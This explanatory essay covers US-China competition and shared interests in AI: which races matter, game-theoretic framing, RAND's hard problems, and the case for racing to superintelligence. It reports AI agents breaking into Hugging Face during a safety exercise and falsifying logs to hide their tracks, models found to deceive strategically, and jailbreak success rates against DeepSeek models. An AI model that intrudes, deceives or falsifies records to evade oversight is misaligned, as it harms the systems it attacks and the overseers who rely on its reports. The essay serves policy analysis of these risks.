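# Shared and Competing Interests of the United States and China in AI, and Which Races Are Worth Running

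## The contests between the United States and China over AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people need intelligence, such as writing, planning, recognising objects in a picture or deciding what a robot should do next. American and Chinese companies lead the field, and both governments treat the technology as a source of wealth and military strength. The rivalry that politicians and journalists call "the AI race" is really several contests, and a country can be ahead in one and behind in another. The two countries also share some fears. Neither government gains if a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a pathogen, or if an AI system escapes its developers' control.

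By November 2026 the two governments were openly competing over AI but had also agreed to hold talks on it. The US Commerce Department announced new limits on renting advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had set up an official dialogue on AI in September, and they met in Shenzhen the same week as these announcements. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

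### One name for several contests

Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, argued in a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *The Myth of the AI Race*, that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan wrongly treats AI as a single race with one winner. Kahl sees countries competing in at least four domains: developing the most advanced models, controlling the chips and data centres that train and run them, influencing which technologies and standards the rest of the world uses, and building AI into physical systems such as robots, factories and military platforms. Because a lead in one domain does not automatically bring a lead in another, he thinks it plausible that the United States and China will each lead in some parts of the field, an outcome he calls asymmetric bipolarity.

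Kahl has also divided the subject differently. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five races. They separate the use of AI in the economy from its use by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and they add a "race to the bottom", in which both sides neglect safety to go faster. They want both countries to avoid that race. Neither list is canonical, but together they give five contests worth distinguishing.

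The most famous contest, among companies as well as countries, is to build the most capable models. A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data, and the best models at any moment are called "the frontier". Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of firms and one between the two superpowers.

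The second contest is over the chips and data centres that supply the computing power ("compute") AI models need. Washington restricts the sale of the best chips to China, and Chinese firms look for ways around the restrictions. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute by renting remote access to machines abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. The November rule targets the rented access.

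Adoption, often called "diffusion" in the literature, is the spread of a technology through firms, public services and armed forces. Some writers, confusingly, use "diffusion" to mean exports to other countries. Adoption matters because AI looks to many economists and strategists like a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, raises productivity in many sectors but only after long complementary changes in how people work. A country that discovers a drug with AI still has to manufacture it. In Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), an interview, Kahl estimated that the United States led in models by a matter of months, but said that China had installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States.

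Military use is a form of adoption with its own stakes. Armed forces already use AI to sort sensor data and suggest targets. Kahl noted that some drones in Ukraine steer themselves to the target once jamming cuts off the pilot. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins".

The last contest is over whose technology other countries use, from chips to chatbots. The supplier earns money and may also gain influence over its customers or access to their data. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

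### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Much of the argument about the frontier concerns systems that do not yet exist, or whose existence people dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A single AGI could write a firm's software and prepare its tax return, each as well as a trained professional. Kahl uses a stricter standard, comparing AGI with the smartest humans, and borrows the phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Kahl adds that nobody agrees on the definitions.

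Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* raises the possibility of a system so good at hacking that it could disable another country's nuclear forces. Whoever controlled such a system might hold a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower every rival, including nuclear powers. That prospect drives the race to superintelligence, the competition to build it before a rival does. But even if superintelligence is built, it might not provide this advantage. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to any network, so a cyberattack cannot easily reach them.

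The vocabulary has become harder to follow since September 2026, when the Trump administration began using "super intelligence", or SI, to mean advanced AI in general. In its November release, the Commerce Department uses "SI chips and servers" to mean hardware that companies already own.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. A smaller, related incident occurred in 2026, when nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, according to a Reuters report that VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites. Such conduct would be loss of control in the full sense if nobody could shut the agents down.

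### Zero-sum, positive-sum and mixed contests

A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain is the other side's loss. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, described the contest over whose technology other countries use in these terms, saying that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and loses if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. Market share is zero-sum because the shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent.

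Both sides can gain from a positive-sum contest or project. Kahl's example is smallpox, which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate at the height of the Cold War. Both got rid of the disease without losing ground to the other.

Most dealings between the United States and China over AI involve both competing and shared interests. Each country wants the stronger armed forces, which is a competitive interest because one country can gain that advantage only to the extent that the other goes without it. But both countries would lose from a nuclear war started by a software error, so they share an interest in avoiding one. In November 2024 the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

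A shared interest does not guarantee that governments will act on it, and game theorists have two standard models of why. Suppose two governments must each choose whether to press ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, so both press ahead, even though both would be better off if both held back. In a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game or stag hunt), each prefers to hold back if the other does, and presses ahead only if it expects the other to.

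Verification, which lets one state check that another is keeping an agreement, can supply much of the confidence needed to resolve a trust dilemma. It is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma that two sides play only once, because a government that sees its rival hold back still has a reason to press ahead. The payoffs have to change, for instance through a penalty for cheating.

It is often unclear which of the two games a writer means. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe and build it anyway. The essay argues that everyone would share the danger but only the winner would get the prize, which is close to a prisoner's dilemma. But it also says that each side races because it fears the other will build AGI first, and a government that races only out of fear might stop if it no longer had that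 fear.

### Races with and without a finish line

The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which ended, at least in the public mind, when Americans landed on the Moon. In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch call such contests definite races. Their simplest example is a marathon, which has a clear finish line and a permanent result, no matter who was ahead at the halfway mark.

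In an indefinite race, there is no clear finish, relative position matters throughout, and wins and losses can be reversed. Prasad and Welch's historical example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster and more heavily armed than any other battleship afloat, and Germany began building its own. Neither navy ever gained a lead that the other could not hope to make up. An editor's note to the article adds that the navies had put too little money into submarines before the war, which shows that a country can keep pace for years in the wrong contest.

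Prasad and Welch classify the AI race as indefinite and conclude that the United States must stay ahead at all times. They argue that even brief Chinese parity could tempt Xi to move against Taiwan before the opportunity closed. Arbel and Tokson also see no finish line but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a lead in AI brings only small, temporary rewards because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the method four months later.

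The two pairs disagree about how much a rival could do with a brief lead. Prasad and Welch support their fear with China's Nationalist government in 1937 and Japan in 1941, both of which went to war believing that time was against them. Those leaders faced years of shifting strength, so their decisions are weak evidence for worrying about a gap of a few months. Prasad and Welch also warn that the first country with economically transformative AI could pull away exponentially in national income. That may be true, but such a loss would be hard to reverse, so it fits their own third mark badly.

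Superintelligence could give the AI race a finish line. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write that if progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could prove decisive. They contrast this with "bounded and jagged" AI, which is brilliant at some tasks, poor at others, and eventually hits limits. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the idea that any single threshold confers omnipotence, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. No evidence available in 2026 settles the question, because the answer depends on how a technology that nobody has built would behave.

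### Five questions to ask of any race

Knowing the shape of a race is not enough to judge whether it is worth running. The following sections use five questions to help judge that. Each question comes from the literature, though no single author lists all five.

1. Does winning leave the winner better off? Governments and firms often have no clear picture of what winning would look like, as *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* observes. Arbel and Tokson say that building superintelligence before anyone can make it safe is "a race toward a brick wall".
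2. Does the running itself endanger both? An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) warned early on that the mere perception of a race would lead every country to rush unsafe systems into use. There is also the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defence, its rival sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe.
3. Can the loser recover? Germany could answer a bad year with more ships the next. A country whose rival held a decisive advantage might get no second chance.
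4. Is the effort worth making if the rival does nothing? The writer Dan Wang, whom another article for the Lowy Institute quotes, wants the United States to build more power stations, revive manufacturing and help workers make use of AI. Americans would gain from all of that even if China stood still. A battleship that a navy builds only to match another navy's battleship is a different kind of purchase.
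5. Is there a finish line? If there is, a costly sprint may make sense. If there is none, a government has to choose a pace that it can keep up for decades, against a rival that, as Kahl says of China, is "not going anywhere".

The answers can conflict. Export controls on chips do poorly on the fourth question, because American firms lose sales and the United States benefits only if China would have used the chips to harm it. The controls may still be justified, but the case for them, unlike the case for a new power station, depends on a judgement about what China would do with the chips.

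## Which interests are shared and which are opposed

Whether the two countries' interests in avoiding an outcome are shared or competitive depends on whether the outcome would harm both countries, wherever it began, and whether one country weakens the other by protecting itself against it.

Interests can be sorted by asking whether an outcome would hurt both countries and whether one country's defence against it would hurt the other. An engineered virus that spreads through airports would reach both Chicago and Shanghai, wherever it started, and an American stockpile of vaccine does China no harm, so preventing that outbreak is a shared interest. A Chinese missile that uses AI to find American ships leaves only the United States worse off, and any American defence that works makes the missile less useful to China, so their interests are opposed. If the answer to both questions is yes, the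 interest is mixed, because each country fears both the outcome and the way the other guards against it. If both answers are no, the matter is one country's own affair.

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, drafted a similar test with the help of an AI model in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. He wants official talks to concentrate on risks that both countries are vulnerable to, that both want to prevent, and that neither can fully protect itself against alone. The last condition is a useful addition, although Bishop's agenda does not always meet it. The agenda includes job losses from AI, which could hurt both countries, but each government can support its own workers without the other's help, so the two have little to negotiate.

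### Mixed motives and relative gains

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that contests of pure opposition are rare. A union and an employer want different wages, but both lose money during a strike. Schelling called such situations mixed-motive games, because each player is partly the other's opponent and partly its partner. Both players would usually prefer any of several agreements to none, but they disagree about which one to sign.

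Schelling also described how a government can exploit a danger it shares with a rival. In a crisis, it can let events drift towards a war that neither side wants, hoping the rival will back down first. Washington and Beijing can both want to avoid a nuclear war and still risk one over Taiwan.

A government may even refuse a deal that would leave it better off. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how often this happens. Robert Keohane and other institutionalists assume that governments mostly care about their own gains, which the literature calls absolute gains. Joseph Grieco and other realists reply that no authority stands above states to protect them, so today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy, and a government must also watch relative gains: who gets more. Grieco put the idea into a formula in 1988:

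U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is what the deal is worth to a government, V is that government's gain, W is the other side's gain, and k measures how much the government minds a gap between the two gains. Suppose that a trade in medical AI would bring the United States 3 and China 5. If Washington does not mind the gap, k is 0 and the deal is worth 3. If k is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 2 × 2, or −1, so Washington turns it down even though the United States would gain 3.

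The formula also suggests why catastrophes are different. Suppose an agreement to prevent a pandemic spares the United States a loss of 100 and China a loss of 110. Washington would refuse only if k were above 10, meaning that it minded each point of Chinese advantage more than ten times as much as it valued a point of its own gain. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured k for either government. But the larger and more equal the losses an agreement prevents, the more a government would have to mind the other's advantage to refuse it.

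Two refinements from 1991 help show where that jealousy should be strongest. Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains matter most when there are only two states, because in a larger group a state that turns down profitable deals falls behind the others that accept them. Robert Powell argued that governments worry about a rival's gain when the rival could later use it in a war worth fighting. The United States and China dominate AI and both their armed forces want it, so relative gains probably matter more here than in, say, the furniture trade.

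Selling advanced chips to China benefits both the American company that earns the money and the Chinese company that gets the computing power. The US government still uses export controls to block many of these sales because it expects China to gain more from them than the United States in the long run.

### Nine outcomes, sorted

The table applies the two questions to nine outcomes that at least one of the governments wants to avoid.

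| Outcome to avoid | Would it harm both, wherever it began? | Does one country's protection weaken the other? | Kind of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of a very capable AI system | Yes, if the system can spread | Not usually, but some safety methods also improve capability | Shared |
| A terrorist's biological weapon, made with AI's help | Yes, if the disease is contagious | No | Shared |
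| Accidental nuclear escalation | Yes | Human control of launches does not; missile defence does | Shared, with disputes over the means |
| A runaway agent's cyberattack | Often, because both countries use much of the same software | Repairs do not; hoarding software flaws does | Mostly shared |
| Theft of an AI model | Only if the thief threatens both | Yes, if the thief is the rival | Opposed between the two, shared against criminals |
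| A shortage of advanced chips | No | Yes, if one country secures its lead by denying chips to the other | Mostly opposed |
| Loss of export markets | No | Yes | Opposed |
| Falling behind in military targeting | No | Yes | Opposed, except for errors that could start a war |
| The Communist Party's loss of political control | Not directly | Not while the controls stay inside China | China's own affair, in principle |

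The United States and China share an interest in preventing AI disasters large enough to harm both countries. Loss of control would do so if the AI system could copy itself abroad or act through the internet, but a smaller failure might not. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists large-scale loss of control among five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries. If an American system wrecked the American power grid without causing damage elsewhere, China would be relatively stronger.

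Terrorism is an easier case. In Hass and Chan's Brookings Institution interview, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Kyle Chan points out that both countries are potential targets for non-state groups that use AI to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The two may not be able to deal with this alone, since a terrorist could use a model from a third country. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts who have met since 2019 in a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University ask whether cooperation between the two countries would be enough.

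The United States and China both want to avoid nuclear escalation, but their interests can conflict over how to protect against it. If China keeps a human in charge of its nuclear weapons, Americans are safer from an accidental launch, and Beijing would welcome that measure. An American missile defence that could stop any Chinese missile would also protect against an accident, but Beijing would not welcome it because China could no longer deter an American attack.

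A cyberattack by an AI agent that has escaped its developers could spread through software that both countries use, as the WannaCry worm did in 2017, when it reached about 150 countries, including China. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that a government could mistake a malfunctioning system for a coordinated attack, and that AI leaves less time to check. Retaliation could then harm both countries even if the original accident did little damage.

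Each government wants to protect its own models from theft and would like to obtain the other's. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China builds it first. But the security measures that keep out Chinese spies also keep out criminals, who might use a stolen model against either country. China therefore benefits somewhat from good security at American companies, even though much of it is meant to stop Chinese spies.

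The Communist Party's interest in political control is the hardest to classify as shared or opposed. Chinese regulators have long prioritized "content security", which means preventing AI systems from producing politically sensitive material. Americans lose nothing when a chatbot in Beijing declines to discuss the Party's history. But many Chinese analysts believe that the United States is determined to undermine the Party, and if Beijing sees foreign chatbots as a means to that end, it will treat its controls as a defence against a rival. The two sides can also misunderstand each other when they discuss "AI safety", because an American official who proposes joint work on it may have bioweapons in mind, while a Chinese official may take the term to include censorship.

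### RAND's five hard problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, have described five hard problems that AGI would create for national security. In RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025), their colleagues Chase and Marcellino considered whether each problem would push the United States and China towards conflict, competition or cooperation.

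The first problem Chase and Marcellino discuss is "wonder weapons", which are unexpected and possibly decisive weapons, such as a missile defence that cancels out a rival's nuclear forces or a cyber weapon that shuts down a country's infrastructure. They find that the prospect of such weapons creates incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation all at once. A country with such a weapon might be tempted to use it, and a country that saw its rival about to get one might feel that it had to strike first. Both would race to avoid being second, but both would also have a reason to reassure each other. Chase and Marcellino expect agreements on restraint and transparency to be extremely difficult. They suggest starting from the November 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, and then discussing how to keep other AI-enabled systems from causing unintended escalation.

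The second problem is a systemic shift in power. AI could change the military balance or a country's influence abroad without any single decisive weapon. They find incentives for both competition and cooperation in this problem. Their example of competition is propaganda. The People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, is interested in using AI to make realistic deepfakes and tailor messages to particular audiences.

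Chase and Marcellino argue that two of the problems call only for cooperation, because neither country will be able to manage them alone. The first is that AI could enable non-experts, including rogue actors, to develop weapons of mass destruction. The second is that "artificial entities with agency", meaning AI systems that pursue aims of their own, could set off a crisis.

The last problem is instability, which they think gives both countries reasons to cooperate and to compete. RAND's later *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which players explore when a government might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress towards AGI. Both countries would lose from a war that started this way, but each might still attack if it thought the alternative was to let the other get AGI first.

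The five verdicts fit the two-question test, and Chase and Marcellino find some reason to cooperate on every problem. But a stronger incentive can outweigh a reason to cooperate, and their verdicts do not measure how strong each incentive is. Both are also American analysts inferring what Beijing would want, partly from speeches and an official white paper.

In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview, Mitre explains that solving one of the five problems can make another worse. A crash programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, would help the United States keep its lead but might spur China to race, and so add to instability. A moratorium on AGI would deal with the danger of a rogue AI but might let China or another country go ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. So both countries may want to avoid artificial entities that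 nobody can control, as Chase and Marcellino conclude, but a moratorium, an obvious way to avoid them, could reopen the competition.

### What the two countries' own documents have in common

In 2025, researchers looked for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate governance documents, which they read in the original languages. They compared the risks that each document covered and the approaches to governance that it favoured. Documents from both countries raised concerns about transparency (whether people can understand how an AI system works) and reliability (whether it does what it should). Both sets also supported consulting many kinds of organisation and using AI itself to improve safety.

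Most of this is a good subject for a first meeting, because neither side has to give anything up. A chatbot that invents a court case mainly harms the people who use it. Each government can insist on better products at home, whatever the other does, and American officials have no reason to mind if Chinese chatbots make fewer mistakes, except that they might win more customers. Shared interests of this kind are little evidence of whether the two could agree on a measure that required sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe.

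There is also evidence of shared concern about catastrophes. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects and examines public statements on the subject by technology and policy leaders in both countries. In September 2025 Chinese authorities published an updated AI safety framework, which covers the possibility that AI could make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, or could replicate itself beyond human control.

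Christina Knight and Scott Singer describe that framework in their Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). They also report that the Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed institution, tested 18 language models in July 2025 for seven kinds of serious risk. The lab found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would deceive people strategically. Spending money on such tests is better evidence of concern than a paragraph in a framework. Knight and Singer caution, however, that talk about AI risks is still more common in China than concrete policy.

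### Disagreements over likelihood and cost

Two governments can be equally eager to avoid a disaster and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose a safety measure would cost each country $2 billion and would certainly prevent an accident that would cost each of them $100 billion. If American officials put the chance of the accident at 5 percent, the measure saves them $5 billion on average, which is more than it costs. If Chinese officials put the chance at 1 percent, it saves them only $1 billion on average, so they refuse to pay for it.

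Better evidence could narrow such a gap. Knight and Singer want the two countries to discuss how to run what they call wet-lab proxy studies. Researchers with different levels of expertise would try to make harmless stand-ins for dangerous substances in a secure laboratory, some with an AI model and some with only the published literature. If the AI users were much faster or more accurate, officials in both countries would share a reason for concern. It is harder to think of an experiment that would settle how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, which does not yet exist. Governments may also misstate what they believe. A government that expects to be asked for concessions has a reason to call the danger remote.

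The same precaution can burden one country much more than the other, which creates the kind of bargaining that Schelling described. Chinese officials could see a limit on the computing power that companies may use to train a model as a way to keep China in second place. American officials could object that the same limit would stop American companies while Chinese ones caught up. A ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download would fall mainly on China, where such models dominate the industry.

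When the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, they wanted to discuss different things. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who were more interested in foreign policy and chip controls. Knight and Singer attribute the talks' failure to this mismatch in expertise and priorities. China may also have been bargaining. If Chinese officials thought the United States wanted a safety agreement more than China did, it made sense to ask for chips in return.

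Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that the two sides regularly share information and research on how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models, without asking for concessions in exchange. Any talks on export controls would take place separately. This could work well for knowledge that each side is happy for the other to have. It would not help much with limits on training or open release, where somebody has to give something up. The proposal leaves red lines and release restrictions until the two sides have built some trust.

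### Weak safeguards in Chinese open models

One country's carelessness can endanger the other. Knight and Singer's example is R1-0528, a model that DeepSeek released for anyone to download. According to US government research that they cite, the model accepts malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. The same research found that standard jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety controls, got harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American systems.

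A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch for misuse and block a user. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer do either. Knight and Singer add that the risk grows when a Chinese model powers many autonomous agents that browse the web and use databases unsupervised. Someone in the United States could use such a system to attack a hospital in China, or the reverse.

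These figures come from the US government, whose country is DeepSeek's main competitor, and they describe a model from 2025, so they are not a reliable guide to every Chinese model in use now. American models pose a danger too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 ran on an American company's models. Whatever the exact numbers, the general problem is that DeepSeek would pay for better safeguards that mostly protect people outside China, who would pay nothing.

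The United States has a mixed interest in helping Chinese companies build better safeguards. American experts could show them how, and Americans would be safer as a result. But safer Chinese models would also compete better with American ones for customers abroad. The gain in safety is probably worth more than the lost sales if the safeguards help prevent a pandemic, but it may not be if they only prevent rude language.

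Knight and Singer cite the case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui as evidence that China can raise its standards under international pressure. In 2018, He announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins to try to make them resistant to HIV. Beijing at first praised the work, then punished him after scientists around the world objected. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that people pass on to their children and set up a national ethics committee. The case is encouraging, but China gave up little wealth or military strength by stopping He's experiments, and it would have to give up more of both to restrain its leading AI companies.

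### Whether safety can be separated from capability

For all these mixed cases, Xiao argues that the two countries should "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities", so that they can keep competing to build better AI while working together on its dangers. Xiao does not expect a grand bargain, but suggests small steps such as exchanges on how to evaluate a model's safety, exercises in which officials practise responding to a system failure, shared definitions of technical terms, and ways to communicate about an incident when nobody is sure who caused it. These steps would help even two governments that deeply distrust each other, because either can stop at any time.

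The objection is that the same AI system produces both the risks and the capabilities, and the same research often improves both safety and capabilities. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares AI safety with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States could share ideas about these locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because they make a bomb safer without making it more powerful. But many techniques for making AI safer have other uses. For instance, developers learned to train language models on people's ratings of their answers, partly so that the models would refuse harmful requests and follow instructions properly. The same training made the models much more useful, and armies also want models that follow instructions.

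Knight and Singer answer this objection by separating the safety research that the two countries could discuss from the research they would withhold. American and Chinese experts could discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses, but would keep their specific tactics secret. They could also discuss filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, but not methods that require access to its inner workings, because those could help a rival build a better model.

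This line is sensible for misuse, because a filter can block a request for a virus recipe without anyone knowing much about how the model works internally. It is less helpful for loss of control, where the worry is that the model itself has goals its developers did not intend. A filter may catch some of what such a model does, but researchers probably have to study the model's internals to identify or change its goals. The rule that makes cooperation politically safe would then exclude some of the research both countries most need.

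When shared and opposed interests conflict, a government has to decide which to put first. National leaders have a special duty to their own citizens, but they also have a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders should pursue national advantage only within that limit rather than simply balance the two duties. On this view, an American president could restrict chip exports to protect a lead, but could not order a reckless race to superintelligence on the grounds that America would probably win.

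Cibralic's rule works only if leaders can agree on which strategies carry a catastrophic risk, and they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. An official who thinks superintelligence is controllable will say that the rule allows the sprint. CNAS does not expect either interest to override the other, and advises policymakers to manage the tension between them. That could be awkward, because CNAS wants Washington both to open diplomatic channels with Beijing that cover AGI and to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing it.

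## The case for reaching superintelligence first

Many people who favour a sprint to superintelligence want the United States to build it first partly because they think the technology would be extremely dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who founded an investment fund after OpenAI fired him, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. The argument has five main premises.

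1. Superintelligence is near. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He expected superintelligence soon afterwards, because AGI could take over the work of AI researchers.
2. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. Billions of automated scientists would pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, and any country without them would be helpless.
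3. China will build it if America does not. Aschenbrenner expects an all-out Chinese effort once Beijing sees what is at stake.
4. An authoritarian victory could be permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who could turn against them. A dictator with perfectly obedient robots would not have to fear a coup or a rebellion.
5. A lead buys time for safety. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months to make sure that it can control its systems, but a country that is two months ahead cannot. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty is a fanciful alternative, because any government that understood the danger would also understand the prize.

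Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party would do with superintelligence, and that the Party might leave other countries alone. He is unwilling to rely on that, given the Party's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

Other supporters of racing accept only some of these premises. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI rather than superintelligence. Prasad and Welch rely more on economic strength than on any decisive weapon. They point out that Germany and Japan entered the Second World War with some better weapons and better-run forces, but lost to the Allies' much larger economies. That history is a good reason to want a large economy but a poor reason to want the best technology first, since the countries that began with a technological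 edge lost. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Prasad and Welch say they would reconsider if existential safety concerns became overwhelming.

President Trump put the case most bluntly when he said in Ireland in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins." He also suggested that winning would help with the technology's risks, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. But Trump does not share Aschenbrenner's fears. The next day he called the warnings about AI "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" and that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Someone who believes this has no reason to use any of a lead to work on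 safety. Trump also uses the term "super intelligence" so loosely that it is unclear whether he has in mind a race with a finish line.

### Amodei and the entente of democracies

Dario Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead in AI, and his company, Anthropic, would profit if they did. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain an advantage in powerful AI by securing its own supply of chips and slowing its adversaries' access to them. The coalition would use AI to strengthen its armed forces and share the technology's benefits with countries that joined it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the idea, wrote that it was gaining support among national security experts and in the technology industry.

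A writer for the magazine Current Affairs called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objected to giving the American military such power under its current commander. This objection is serious for anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's fourth premise, because obedient robots would serve an elected leader who wanted to stay in office just as well as a dictator.

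For several years Amodei mostly argued for speed combined with care. In an Anthropic statement after the 2025 Paris AI summit, he said that democracies had to lead. He expected his "country of geniuses" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. In January 2026 he was still urging democracies to outpace autocracies while avoiding catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.

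Amodei's position changed in September 2026. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI systems could pursue an aim nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

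Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

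Amodei has changed his mind about how fast the leader should go, but he still wants democracies to lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses a passage in which Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Two months later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable" and that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

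### Whether the advantage would be decisive

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but a US-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect.

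Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so an American president would hesitate to use an advanced new army against it if Beijing could still destroy Los Angeles. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would defeat the nuclear weapons too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile launched.

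James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. Fearon starts from Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads, but an American invasion would still be too dangerous to attempt.

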